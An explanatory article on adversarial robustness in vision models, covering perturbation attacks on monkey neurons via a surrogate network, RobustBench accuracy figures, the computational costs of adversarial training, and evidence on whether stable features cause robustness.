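The researchers couldn't compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a substitute, with an added output for each recording site. They ran PGD on this model and showed the monkey the clean and altered images for a tenth of a second each. They then used the recorded responses to improve the model, and repeated the cycle over six days. For perturbations of length 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

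Penultimate units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey neural sites, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The true gap between the adversarially trained networks and the sites is probably wider, because a better model of the neurons would have found stronger attacks on them. The network figures also come from a search, but a far more thorough one, with full access to the weights and 100 restarts.

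The perturbations could be very small. People who compared clean images with versions altered by a perturbation of length 1 detected the difference 51 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A length of about 4 was enough, on average, to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its favourite. At length 10, the responses were much stronger than those to the favourite category, although the altered pictures usually didn't look like that category.

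Guo and colleagues suggest that monkeys' recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain corrects errors by combining many neurons. Single-unit measurements can't establish either explanation, because small coordinated changes in many units can add up to an error. A robust ResNet-50, for example, computes its label from 2,048 penultimate units and can mislabel an image even if each unit is as stable as a neuron.

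### The best results and what they cost

As of July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench kept 75.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, according to *VanillaBench*. Its clean accuracy was 93.6 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for the best unprotected model. The robust model combines a large adversarially trained network with MeanSparse, a method that removes small deviations of features from their averages. Amini and colleagues, who introduced MeanSparse in 2024, also reported 62.1 percent on ImageNet at 4/255, a record at the time.

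Smaller ImageNet models do less well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested a ConvNeXt-S with 50 million parameters on 1,000 images and reported 75.0 percent clean accuracy and 53.6 percent under AutoAttack. A transformer with twice as many parameters reached 49.6 percent under AutoAttack, so robustness does not depend on size alone.

*VanillaBench* measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose by comparing them with unprotected models of the same or a closely related architecture. The average loss is 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. One robust ImageNet model was 0.4 points more accurate than its counterpart, but some of the unprotected models were trained with older recipes.

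Adversarial training also takes more computation. Ten-step PGD adds ten gradient calculations to each weight update. A single-step attack needs much less computation but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a single-step method that failed this way in half its runs. An added safeguard prevented the failure in all four test runs, and a ResNet-18 then reached 50.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. One multi-step method did better but took several times as much computation.

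### Do stable features cause the robustness?

The clearest evidence that changing a network's features can make it more robust comes from replacing LLaVA's vision encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues left the language model and connecting layers unchanged, so any improvement under attack came through the new features. Nie and colleagues replaced only CLIP's patch-embedding layer, and their result also supports a causal role for features. In a certified network, the proof of robustness includes this causal link.

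In an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, it's harder to tell whether stable features cause robustness or only accompany it, because the same training produces both. One way to investigate is to change the activations directly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports that strengthening some activations and weakening others in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.0 points. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all of several attacks. The attacks didn't include AutoAttack, so the real gain may be smaller.

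*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) compared adversarially trained networks with networks that add random noise to their responses, as biological neurons do. The two types arranged their features differently. In the noisy networks, the features of clean and attacked images overlapped. This overlap can make it harder for later layers to tell the two apart, but it doesn't prevent the attack from shifting the features.

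A robust label doesn't require every feature to be stable, because features can move a long way in directions that don't affect the class scores. The classifier's robustness depends only on stability in the directions that do affect them. Stability in the other directions still matters to anyone who reuses the features, because a new task may depend on those directions.
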